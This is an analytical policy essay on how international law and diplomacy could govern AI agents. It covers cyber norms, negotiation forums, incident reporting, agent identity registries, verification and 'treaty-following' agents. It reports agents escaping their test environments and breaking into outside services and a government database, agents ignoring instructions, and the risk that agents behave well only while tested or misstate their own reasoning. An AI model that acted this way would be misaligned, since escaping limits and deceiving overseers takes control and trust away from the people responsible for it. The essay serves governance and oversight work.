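The norm on territory raises the same question about knowledge as due diligence does. It also covers only "internationally wrongful acts", and a private company's accident, as in the case of the test agent, is not normally one. The norm on requests for help is easier to adapt. An agent's attack on a hospital endangers patients just as much when the agent has no malicious owner, so governments could agree to answer such requests whatever the cause.

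The norm on vulnerabilities suits a researcher who finds one flaw and reports it to the software's maker. But Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of previously unknown flaws on its own, as Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) report in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*. Responsible reporting on that scale would also require sorting the flaws by severity, because a small team of volunteer maintainers cannot fix thousands at once. States could also read the norm to cover flaws in the agents themselves. A developer often cannot remove a learned behavior the way it would fix a line of code, but reporting the flaw would still let others take precautions.

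The supply-chain norm clearly covers an attacker who corrupts training data so that an agent later misbehaves. It less clearly covers harmful behavior that emerges by accident in training, though the reasonable steps for detecting either problem would be much the same. The norm gives little guidance on whether a company should release a powerful agent. Under it, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but a dual-use agent may not count as one.

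The two norms that do not cover straying agents are also the two that directly restrict a government's own operations abroad. A government whose military agent shut down the hospital could truthfully say it had not intended the damage and so had not broken the norm on critical infrastructure. The lack of intent would not excuse it from legal responsibility for a breach of sovereignty, so binding law, as most NATO members read it, is stricter here than the voluntary norm. States could narrow the difference by agreeing that a government should not release an agent it knows may spread to hospitals or power grids.

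None of the eleven norms clearly requires a state or company to warn potential victims when its agent escapes. *Corfu Channel* provides a basis for such a norm, since Albania was at fault for not warning the ships.

### Do existing rules suffice?

In Just Security, staff of the Partnership on AI argue that governments already have many of the legal, normative and institutional tools they need, if they apply them properly and adapt them to particular uses. The Partnership on AI concedes that enforcement is weak, liability is unclear and national laws conflict. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, by Haataja, partly supports their argument. It finds that the core legal issues are not new, but that autonomy makes states more likely to break the law.

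Others think the legal foundations themselves are failing. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence "depend on identifiable human intent", which is missing when agents act before people can decide. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) holds that the slow process of tracing AI harms to the people responsible is not feasible in the long term. To show the scale of the problem, the Carnegie Endowment cites a case in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each.

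The Partnership on AI's side is right about the military agent. Attribution to a state depends on who deployed the agent, not on what anyone intended, and the forty seconds do not change the state's obligations afterwards.

Speed does weaken the criminal responsibility of individual commanders. Malik and colleagues note that the Yugoslavia tribunal required commanders to have information that put them on notice of subordinates' crimes, and that awareness of just any risk was not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court is broader and also covers commanders who should have known. But an agent may finish its operation before it produces any warning. The state could then compensate the hospital while no officer goes to prison.

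Saito, Godsoe and Phan identify another rule that was built around human decisions. In war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes harm in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes the harm. A volunteer hacker who gives a group of agents a broad goal and leaves them to pursue it seems to meet neither condition, so the hacker might keep that protection, as factory workers who make weapons do.

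One objection is that the guidance treats laying a mine as direct participation, although the mine explodes long after the person has left. Saito and colleagues answer that the person who laid the mine fixed the decisive choices in advance, while the hacker left them to the software. The difference is real, but it shrinks as the hacker's instructions become more precise, because a hacker who specifies the target and the damage has made most of the choices that matter.

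The critics are right that the law leaves gaps in the cases of the criminal and the test agent. The larger problem is that a private company ran the agent, and international law places few duties on companies. Speed matters less, because Articles 4 and 8 would still not apply if the company's agent had taken three weeks to disable the hospital. More time would help only if the company's government learned of the attack and had a duty to act.

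Speed matters more when a government responds to an attack. Suppose the hospital's government uses an agent that instantly disables any server an attack seems to come from, and the server belongs to a university in an uninvolved country. Countermeasures are lawful only against the responsible state, so the hospital's government would itself be responsible for a wrongful act, under the same Article 4 that makes the military command's state responsible. The law covers this situation, but a government that wants to obey it may have to confine the agent to its own networks or have a person approve each action against a foreign server.

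New rules can also leave victims worse off. Nayak and colleagues, who call existing law structurally inadequate, propose a treaty that would make a state responsible for an autonomous cyber system's actions "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". A state could avoid responsibility by showing that people had enough control over the system, measured by a score the paper defines, and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The military agent that strayed into the hospital acted outside its limits. Its state is responsible for the harm to the hospital under existing law, but would not be under the proposed treaty if the agent had scored high enough.

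## Who should negotiate rules for AI agents, and by what decision rule

Existing law helps victims least when a company's AI agent harms them by doing something the company did not intend, and governments can change that only by agreeing on new rules. They would have to decide who negotiates, how the negotiators reach decisions, whether the result is legally binding, and what role companies play. The cyber talks suggest an answer to each question, but some of those answers do not suit AI agents well.

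### Where governments stood in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The governments with the most influence over the technology disagreed about whether to govern it together.

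President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) that he also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. Fu invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had promoted.

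The European Commission and the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most capable models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

These positions concern advanced AI in general, so they only hint at what each government would accept on agents. The United States evidently objects to a global authority over AI but is still open to some agreements with rivals. On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, it and China announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue to be held in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

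France had called the Security Council meeting of 23 September, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what four invited speakers proposed:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and agreements that promote technical ways to make AI safe by design.
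- **Sam Altman**, head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities.
- **Dario Amodei**, head of Anthropic, wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also proposed common tests for loss of control and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
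- **Clement Delangue**, head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did.

All four also wanted better incident reporting. But they focused on what the rules should contain, and none of the proposals Xinhua reports settles which states would write the rules or how those states would decide.

### An earlier attempt to learn from cyber

The Paris Peace Forum, which organises work among supporters of the 2018 Paris Call, had already examined cyber policy as a model for AI. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) drew on five workshops with security companies, researchers and international organisations, and a survey of 50 people from 20 countries. Most respondents came from Europe and North America, and Microsoft helped fund the work. The survey therefore reflects the views of people already involved in such cooperation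 and does not show what governments would accept.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet credit cyber diplomacy with forums that build trust through consensus, agreement that international law applies to cyberspace, a growing role for companies and other non-state participants, and practical cooperation in specialised networks, such as those of computer emergency response teams. They fault it for slow negotiations, trouble deciding which threats matter most, fragmented rules and weak enforcement. The growing role for non-state participants looks doubtful now that states have kept so many of them out of the Global Mechanism.

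Their report also contains a five-step test for whether a risk needs new rules. A negotiator checks whether existing cyber rules cover the subject, whether they work, what gaps remain, and whether adapting them would take less effort than writing new ones, and then chooses. If the risk is that a criminal uses an agent to lock a hospital's files, the negotiator would probably choose to adapt the existing rules, because the norm on crime covers the subject and police forces already have channels for pursuing suspects abroad.

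The test works less well for an agent that attacks the hospital by mistake, because Rice and Lindsey Curtet limited their report to deliberate harm. But seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they warned in a short passage on agents that harmful actions may not reflect anybody's intent, and that governments would then urgently need to work out what responsible behaviour means.

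### Membership: a few capable states or all 193

The cyber record suggests that small groups write rules and large groups get other countries to accept them. Groups of no more than 25 experts produced the eleven norms, and the working groups open to every UN member reaffirmed them without adding any. Lewis holds that including more countries dilutes an agreement. Every extra government brings interests that the text has to accommodate.

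The case for negotiating in a small group is stronger for AI agents than it was for cyber operations. Many governments can train hackers, but the companies that build the most advanced AI are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. Those two governments could regulate most of the leading developers under their own laws.

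But agents also do harm in countries that don't build them. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia would have no seat in talks between Washington and Beijing. Other AI initiatives outside the UN also leave out many countries. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a UN review of seven of these initiatives, which found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

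Excluding those countries would be unfair and would also create practical problems. If an agent attacks a hospital from rented servers in a country that had no say in the rules, officials there have less reason to answer an urgent request to shut the servers down. Rules made by a few states would also miss many operators, who can run open-weight models from almost anywhere.

Governments can negotiate different rules in different groups. The countries that host leading developers could agree on how companies train and test agents, while all UN members negotiate what one state owes another when an agent causes harm across a border. China would probably reject the smaller group as one of Fu's "small circles" unless it were a founding member, and the United States might resist the larger one, but both have already accepted a group made up of only the two of them.

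In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) propose spreading the work much more widely, arguing that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI. Separate bodies can move without waiting for one another, but according to the Paris Peace Forum's report, bodies working in parallel on cyber policy duplicated effort and left gaps. Two forums with clearly divided tasks would avoid most of these problems.

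### Decision rule: consensus or voting

Under the consensus rule, states produced cyber texts that every major power could accept and that prohibited little that any of them wanted to do. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the UN's process may also reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are a second test of consensus. Governments discussed these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members also decide by consensus. In 2024, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, an expert group was still discussing how to define the weapons, how humanitarian law applies to them and how to ensure compliance. Its chair recorded the points of agreement in a "rolling text", and a substantial report was due in 2026.

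In September 2026, ministers and UN officials meeting in New York urged the convention's members to open negotiations on a binding treaty that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to write them, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules.

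Supporters of consensus can point out that the major military powers allowed the drafting to begin and will take part in it, but it took 13 years just to agree to draft. If governments opened talks on agents in 2027 and moved at the same speed, they would start drafting in 2040. Leaving the text's legal force open also gives any delegation that fears it may become binding a reason to weaken every sentence. The cyber experts of 2015 avoided that problem by making their norms voluntary from the start.

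Voting is faster than consensus, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty showed in 2013. But a majority can't make the United States regulate its companies, and an outvoted American government could stay out of the agreement. This is a bigger problem for agents than for most subjects, because the United States is the state most likely to vote no and is home to many of the leading developers. The Security Council can bind every UN member by a vote, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

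So consensus among the governments that host developers is hard to avoid for the rules themselves, but a majority could settle procedural questions. It could decide which technical experts to hear, for example, a decision that a single state can now block in the Global Mechanism's plenary. Changing that body's rules would itself require consensus, but a new forum wouldn't have to inherit them. The General Assembly can create forums by majority vote, as it did with the rival cyber groups of 2018, so supporters could write the procedure into the founding resolution. A government that dislikes the procedure might stay away, however, and without the United States and China a forum on agents would have little to regulate.

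### Form: a voluntary norm or a treaty first

The history of cyber negotiations suggests that governments agree on voluntary norms more easily than on binding ones, and that the norms then stay voluntary. Russia accepted the 2015 norms as a first step towards binding obligations, and ten years later it was still asking for those obligations.

As with cyber norms, voluntary texts on AI are easier to agree on than binding ones. The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. In February 2025, Rice and Lindsey Curtet found that support for it was still limited.

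However, a voluntary text could achieve more for AI agents than it has for cyber operations, because a government can make an international standard compulsory for its companies, while no higher authority can make a government stop breaking a cyber norm. Banking rules work this way. Basel III, a set of bank capital requirements that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis, is not a treaty, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that most major financial jurisdictions follow it.

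This approach works only for things a government can order its own companies to do. A hospital that wins damages against a foreign developer needs a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment, and a voluntary norm can't oblige that court to act. Compensation is therefore a better subject for a treaty.

A treaty on harm by companies' agents may be realistic, because governments more readily accept binding rules about private wrongdoing than about their own operations. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime has 76 parties, and the UN completed its own cybercrime convention in 2024. States have no comparable treaty on hacking by their intelligence services. However, a government that hosts large AI companies would have more to lose from a treaty on their agents than from one against criminals.

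The much more ambitious Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, with robust means of enforcement. Its more than 200 prominent signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

On the call's first anniversary, three campaign groups pressed for a specific limit. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. On 24 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged nations to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His timetable ends almost eleven months after the call's deadline. In early December, no agreement of the kind the call demanded was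 in sight.

The deadline gave governments 15 months, less than a single GGE usually had between its creation and its report. A narrower limit would have better prospects. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could attract wide support because a treaty already bans the weapons themselves, but it would not have prevented any of the agent incidents of 2026. A comparably narrow rule for agents might forbid companies from testing an agent's hacking skills on a system with any route to the public internet.

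### Companies: kept out, consulted or bound

When governments keep companies out of cyber talks, they negotiate without the people who run most of the networks. Excluding companies from talks on AI agents would do more harm. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of 2025, Hugging Face detected the breach of its own systems, and OpenAI held the records that explained it. Governments also lack the means to check what companies tell them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than a major AI company spends in a week.

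Governments now listen to companies more than they did in 2013, when cyber negotiators sat through a technology company's dinner in silence. But the three chief executives who briefed the Security Council did not help draft anything. Governments have good reason to be cautious about giving companies a larger role. Rice and Lindsey Curtet mention conflicts of interest and lobbying for self-regulation, and a developer that helps write a safety test may favour one that its own agents pass.

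Companies can also make their own promises. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacks enforcement.

Nobody enforces Macron's first Paris Call, which supports the objection. A shutdown mechanism also helps only if somebody decides to use it, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the June 2026 alert.

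Negotiators should consult companies on evidence and drafts but not give them a vote. Governments should bind the companies through national law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic means American law. California and other states can also regulate them, but only the federal government can commit the United States to an international agreement. In September, that government opposed global rules more openly than any other.

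### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. They caution that a crisis does not guarantee progress, but say that international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis led to Basel III and a new international board to monitor financial stability.

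They identify four things that help governments turn a crisis into lasting rules: agreement that there is a crisis, leaders with accepted authority, existing institutions, and aligned incentives. All four were present to some degree in the financial crisis, because every major economy faced failing banks at once and finance ministries already had forums for meeting.

WannaCry, their example from cyber, fits the argument badly. They write that the attack produced little international governance "precisely because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms". No institution was in charge of responding, but the fifth GGE was midway through its work when the ransomware reached British hospitals in May 2017, and it could have recommended new norms. The governments still didn't compromise, and the talks collapsed the following month.

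Lewis's point that cyber operations never threatened a state's existence fits that outcome better. On this view, whether governments accept limits depends less on the size of a crisis than on whether they fear for themselves.

Some leaders do fear AI in that way. In September 2026, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. But the US government, whose agreement matters most, has yet to express that fear publicly. In the same week, Trump promised to encourage "super intelligence", "not rein it in".

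Agents could still change that calculation, as cyber weapons did not. An agent that escapes control may harm its operator first, whereas a state's hackers normally harm somebody else. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal services before they reached Hugging Face. An army or intelligence service that relies on agents therefore has a selfish reason to want both its own agents and its rivals' under control. This doesn't apply to spying with obedient agents, because the spying state gains from it and has no reason to stop.

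The incidents of 2026 were too small to test this. The American–Chinese channel and the Security Council meeting both followed the breach of Hugging Face within three months, but neither created a binding rule, and the two governments might have set up the channel without the breach.

Governments do not always need a crisis to agree on rules. They negotiated the cybercrime conventions without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, although these conventions mostly restrict conduct that governments already wanted to punish. Waiting for a catastrophe would also be reckless if it involved agents that nobody could stop. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts and agreeing on red lines in advance, so that negotiators have something to adopt when political resistance weakens. A treaty on compensation for harm by straying agents would be a good first draft, because willing governments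 could write it now without the consent of the United States or China.

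## How compliance by AI agents could be checked or built in

Nobody inspects a state's networks to see whether it follows the eleven cyber norms. Victims usually learn of a breach from the damage, and governments may then take years to name the attacker. Rules for AI agents would be just as hard to enforce unless agents are easier to check than hackers.

Arms control gives some idea of what inspections add to an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five arrangements for controlling technologies with both civilian and military uses. Under the START I nuclear treaty, American and Russian inspectors could stay at some of each other's facilities around the clock and search any vehicle large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons until defectors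 exposed the programme. Even inspectors can miss things, as they did with Iran's secret nuclear work, which an Iranian opposition group revealed in 2002. Governments also worry about what inspectors might learn. The United States rejected one method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information, and AI developers have similar secrets to protect.

### What inspectors could check

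Few companies build the most capable agents, so a rule requiring them to test each new model before release would be fairly easy to check. Inspectors would have few sites to visit and could repeat the tests. But *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) warns that an agent that passes a security assessment today may behave less safely next month in another environment. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do once a customer connects it to new tools.

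Developers also train and run these models on thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a team of hackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states declare what they use their large data centres for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work is genuine and follows the rules, and that the state has left no large group of chips out of its declaration. They could find out whether a developer had kept training a model that states had agreed to halt, or had released one widely without the agreed safeguards.

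The inspectors could draw on six kinds of evidence: records that the chips keep, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. The last three rely on people and need little new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, states could probably cheat the first three until engineers make substantial progress.

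Companies that sell access to agents hold logs of what the agents do. An investigator with those logs could check whether a company followed rules on conduct, such as keeping its agent inside a test environment or closing an account that someone was using for attacks. An article in Balsillie Papers points out that when a system acts within milliseconds, people can only reconstruct its decisions afterwards, so somebody has to keep usable records. But the logs are private and contain customers' data, so unless a law lets an auditor search them, outsiders see only what the company chooses to show.

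Open-weight models are a large gap in these checks. Baker and colleagues deal with thousands of chips running for months, but a single hacking agent needs far fewer, and its power use would fall within a sensor's margin of error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a stronger measure, chips that run only models approved by an international authority. This would require controls on a large share of the world's AI chips, and governments that reject a global authority over AI would be unlikely to accept it.

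Still, an attacker who uses an open-weight model may depend on companies that could notice the misuse. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a tool that a Russian government-backed group used against Ukrainian targets. The tool sent its queries to an open model through Hugging Face, which could have seen them. Attackers also need servers and often a way to pay for them, and governments could require the firms that sell these services to watch for suspicious use.

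States will also shield their own agents. The EU's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and an international agreement might well do the same.

| Feature of AI agents | Rule it could make checkable | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Few leading developers | Companies test new models before release | Changes that others make to a model after its release |
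| Large data centres | No large training run or mass deployment in breach of agreed limits | An agent that runs on a few chips |
| Providers' logs | Companies keep agents within limits and close accounts used for attacks | Agents on the operator's own machines, and logs that a company withholds |

Inspectors could check how companies develop and supply AI agents much more easily than they could check how intelligence services use them. A promise not to send agents into foreign power grids would be about as hard to verify as the existing norm against damaging critical infrastructure, because a state could break the promise with one agent running on a few government computers.

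### Incident reports

Inspectors would miss most individual acts by AI agents, so governments also need companies to report when an agent does something it should not. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape. The main reporting rules come from three US states and the EU.

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline |
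|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

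Which incidents a law covers matters more than how quickly companies must report them. California's law covers, among other incidents, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. According to Fischer and Presta, no agent's escape has yet clearly met the American definition. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's portal for health statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. With a 72-hour deadline, the government would have known weeks earlier, but only if the law covered break-ins that injured nobody.

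The European definition causes similar trouble. OpenAI reported the breach of Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

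A deadline also does little good if it starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have met such a 72-hour deadline in 2026, because the longest delays came before discovery, while the evidence was in logs that nobody had searched or connected.

An international version could build on the UN's directory of contacts, but the directory doesn't oblige one government to call another, and companies aren't in it. States would have to agree on several further things:

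- A common definition that includes near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test and does no damage. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to adopt common standards for classifying such failures, which could serve as a model.
- A duty for companies to search their logs regularly, so that they can't postpone a deadline by not looking.
- A route from the company to the victim. OpenAI could have reported to an American agency, for example, which would then have had a day to alert its Australian counterpart through the directory.
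- A minimum content, including when the agent acted, which accounts and addresses it used, and whether it is still running.
- Limits on how governments and courts may use a prompt report against the company that files it. Otherwise the company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible.

These terms suit accidents and crimes, but a government whose intelligence service sent the agent would not report it, whatever the deadline. Governments might also hesitate to tell a rival state about an accident at a leading company, because the report could reveal how the company tests its models.

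### Tying an agent to its operator

An identity scheme for AI agents is meant to shorten searches like the one that followed the Hugging Face breach. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme that 25 specialists from universities, AI companies and standards bodies worked on in August, and compare the agent's identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner.

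Suppose a company runs an agent that books medical appointments, and the agent floods a foreign hospital's website with requests. With a credential that uses digital signatures, the hospital could trace it as follows:

1. Before using the agent, the company proves its legal identity to a registry.
2. The registry issues an identifier for the agent and links it to the company, without making the link public.
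3. The agent signs its requests with a secret key. The hospital's website checks the signature and confirms that the credential is still valid.
4. After the flood of requests, the hospital asks the registry who is behind the identifier, and the registry answers if the law allows it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also proposes that the credential state what the agent may do, expire after a set time, and be impossible for the agent to pass on. The company would also have to renew it when the underlying model changes materially. An outside registry matters because many agents now supply their own identifying information. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the "agent cards" that describe agents' abilities and operators are self-declared, so a dishonest operator can publish any card it likes.

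China has built a national scheme that divides the information linking an AI agent to its owner between two agencies. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the bodies that run the scheme, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The Ministry of Public Security knows the owner's identity, and the State Information Center knows which pseudonym belongs to which agent, so a legal authority has to compel both to identify an owner. The scheme was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The split keeps websites and business partners from identifying owners, but He and colleagues concede that it can't stop a state that compels both agencies. A foreign hospital trying to identify an agent's owner would also depend on the Chinese authorities to make the request for it.

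Estonia plans to give AI agents identification codes, according to Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’*. Prime Minister Kristen Michal wants owners to be able to set precise limits on their agents, such as allowing an agent to read data but not change it, or to spend only up to a fixed sum. He hopes the scheme will become an international standard, but he has not said when it will start, how Estonia will enforce it, or whether it will cover foreign companies' agents that handle Estonian data.

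Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what can go wrong without such a scheme. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Researchers at the security company Wiz then got into its database and found that these accounts had only 17,000 human owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and that people could post while posing as agents. Roytburg (2026) reports Wiz's finding that the vast majority of the supposed agents were not autonomous.

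A victim of ten Moltbook accounts could not have told whether one operator or ten ran them. A registry that checked owners' identities would have solved that problem. But Wiz also found that the database exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, the codes that prove an agent's identity to the site, and a registry would not have prevented that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that anyone holding a valid token could act as the agent and feed it malicious instructions. A victim that trusted the token would then accuse an innocent owner. Signing with keys that stay on each owner's computer would make bulk theft harder, but a hacker who controls the computer could still use the key.

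The main limit of any credential is that agents can avoid identity checks by entering a network through a software flaw. They may still need servers or, as OpenAI's agents did, accounts on other services. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more information before an agent does something risky, such as renting AI chips or opening a bank account. Such checks would catch careless companies more often than criminals, who can register under a front man's name. A government could also issue false credentials to its own AI agents, as governments do with passports for spies.

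### Treaty-Following AI

Inspections, reports and credentials all leave the agent free to break a rule. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes building the rule into agents that states deploy. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that required it to breach a designated treaty.

The article first argues that AI agents could make it harder for governments to trust each other to keep treaties. A government might deploy agents that are loyal but disregard the law, which the article calls "henchmen". Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government. Other governments could not tell whether officials had ordered the breach and would probably assume they had. Even a government that meant to keep its word would then struggle to convince others. Human officials provide some protection because they may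 refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. The article cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to machines, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

Two or more states would negotiate a new treaty setting out what their AI agents must not do, and promise to deploy only agents that follow it. The agents would follow this treaty rather than try to follow all of international law. The article starts with new treaties because if the approach fails for them, it is unlikely to work for existing ones. The text could be much longer than diplomats are used to, since agents can read long documents quickly. It might list particular undersea cables or data centres instead of referring to "critical infrastructure".

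States could adopt a text that is not legally binding and still design their agents to treat it as law. This may be the most interesting part of the proposal for anyone who has followed the cyber norms, because it would give a voluntary text practical force.

Suppose a treaty forbids disrupting listed hospitals, and a military command orders its agent to shut down a data centre that an enemy arms manufacturer uses. The agent might reason as follows:

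1. It notices a possible breach, because a listed hospital rents servers in the same building.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers what "disrupting" could mean. Would a ten-minute outage count?
3. If the text is unclear, it consults the other sources that the treaty allows, such as earlier rulings.
4. It estimates how likely a breach is and compares this with the level of risk that the treaty accepts.
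5. If the risk is too high, it refuses the order and may suggest an alternative, such as disabling only the manufacturer's own servers.

The agent would interpret the treaty first, since it has to decide before it acts. It could apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a reader considers the usual meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose and how states have applied the treaty in practice. A government could interfere with the last of these by publishing large amounts of false evidence of state practice, much as a pro-Russian network has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what chatbots say.

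The article therefore also describes a treaty with its own definitions and tribunal. Human judges would rule on disputes and hypothetical cases, and the agents would follow those rulings. States would have a single authority to settle conflicting interpretations of the treaty, but they might leave it if the tribunal's rulings departed too far from what they had intended.

For states to trust each other's agents, inspectors would have to confirm that the agents in use were the approved ones and had not been changed. They would no longer have to find out what orders officials had given. Inspectors could compare a running model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of an approved copy. States could also require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server that audited a random sample of its legal judgments. A government could evade both checks by using a hidden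 data centre or agents that a private firm nominally ran. Many states would struggle to hide a data centre, according to the article, but an agent running on a few chips would still escape notice.

Secrecy is a harder problem. *Treaty-Following AI* presents the proposal as a way to reduce intrusive inspections, because the limits are built into the agent. But a rival state can rely on those limits only if it can check them, and the agents of most concern to it run on military and intelligence networks. The article leaves open how anyone could verify agents there. Until somebody solves that problem, the scheme is better suited to agents whose work other states can observe, such as those that deliver benefits one state has promised another.

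### Two objections to treaty-following agents

One objection is that unsettled law gives an agent no clear instruction. The experts and governments who debated the Tallinn Manual could not agree on whether merely entering a foreign server breaches sovereignty. An agent told to obey international law would have to choose an interpretation, and it would tend to choose its own government's.

*Treaty-Following AI* accepts that no text can foresee every case, but argues that states can define the disputed terms in advance and leave the rest to the tribunal. It also expects states to want agents that choose, among defensible readings, the one that favours their own side, as government lawyers do. Small differences between the two sides' agents might be tolerable if both kept to the core of the treaty.

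This reply works for a narrow treaty but not for the broad questions that have divided cyber negotiators. In July 2025 states could not keep a test for the use of force even in a non-binding report, so they are unlikely to write one precise enough for software. The article concedes that time pressure or shallow agreement may rule out detailed texts. A list of protected hospitals is more realistic, because governments can agree on it without deciding what sovereignty means.

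The other objection is that current agents sometimes disregard instructions, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. An agent that ignores its operator may also ignore a treaty. It may behave well only while it thinks somebody is testing it, or write down legal reasoning that differs from what led to its decision.

*Treaty-Following AI* agrees that today's agents are too unreliable for direct use and says its proposal is for more capable agents that may arrive in the near to medium term. The paper expresses hope that government interest would speed up the necessary research. It also suggests that states may not need to understand how an agent reasons, because they could test it on many cases until every state accepted its answers. People assess human judges in the same way, by whether their rulings are consistent, without being able to read their minds.

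The comparison with judges is weak because a judge rules in public and usually gives reasons that a higher court can review, while a military agent would act in secret, possibly thousands of times a day. An agent that made 10,000 decisions a year involving the treaty and got 99.9 per cent of them right would still breach it ten times. The article itself warns that a more capable agent might justify a breach so skilfully that human reviewers could not detect the flaw. States would therefore also need limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as blocking its connection to networks that the treaty protects.

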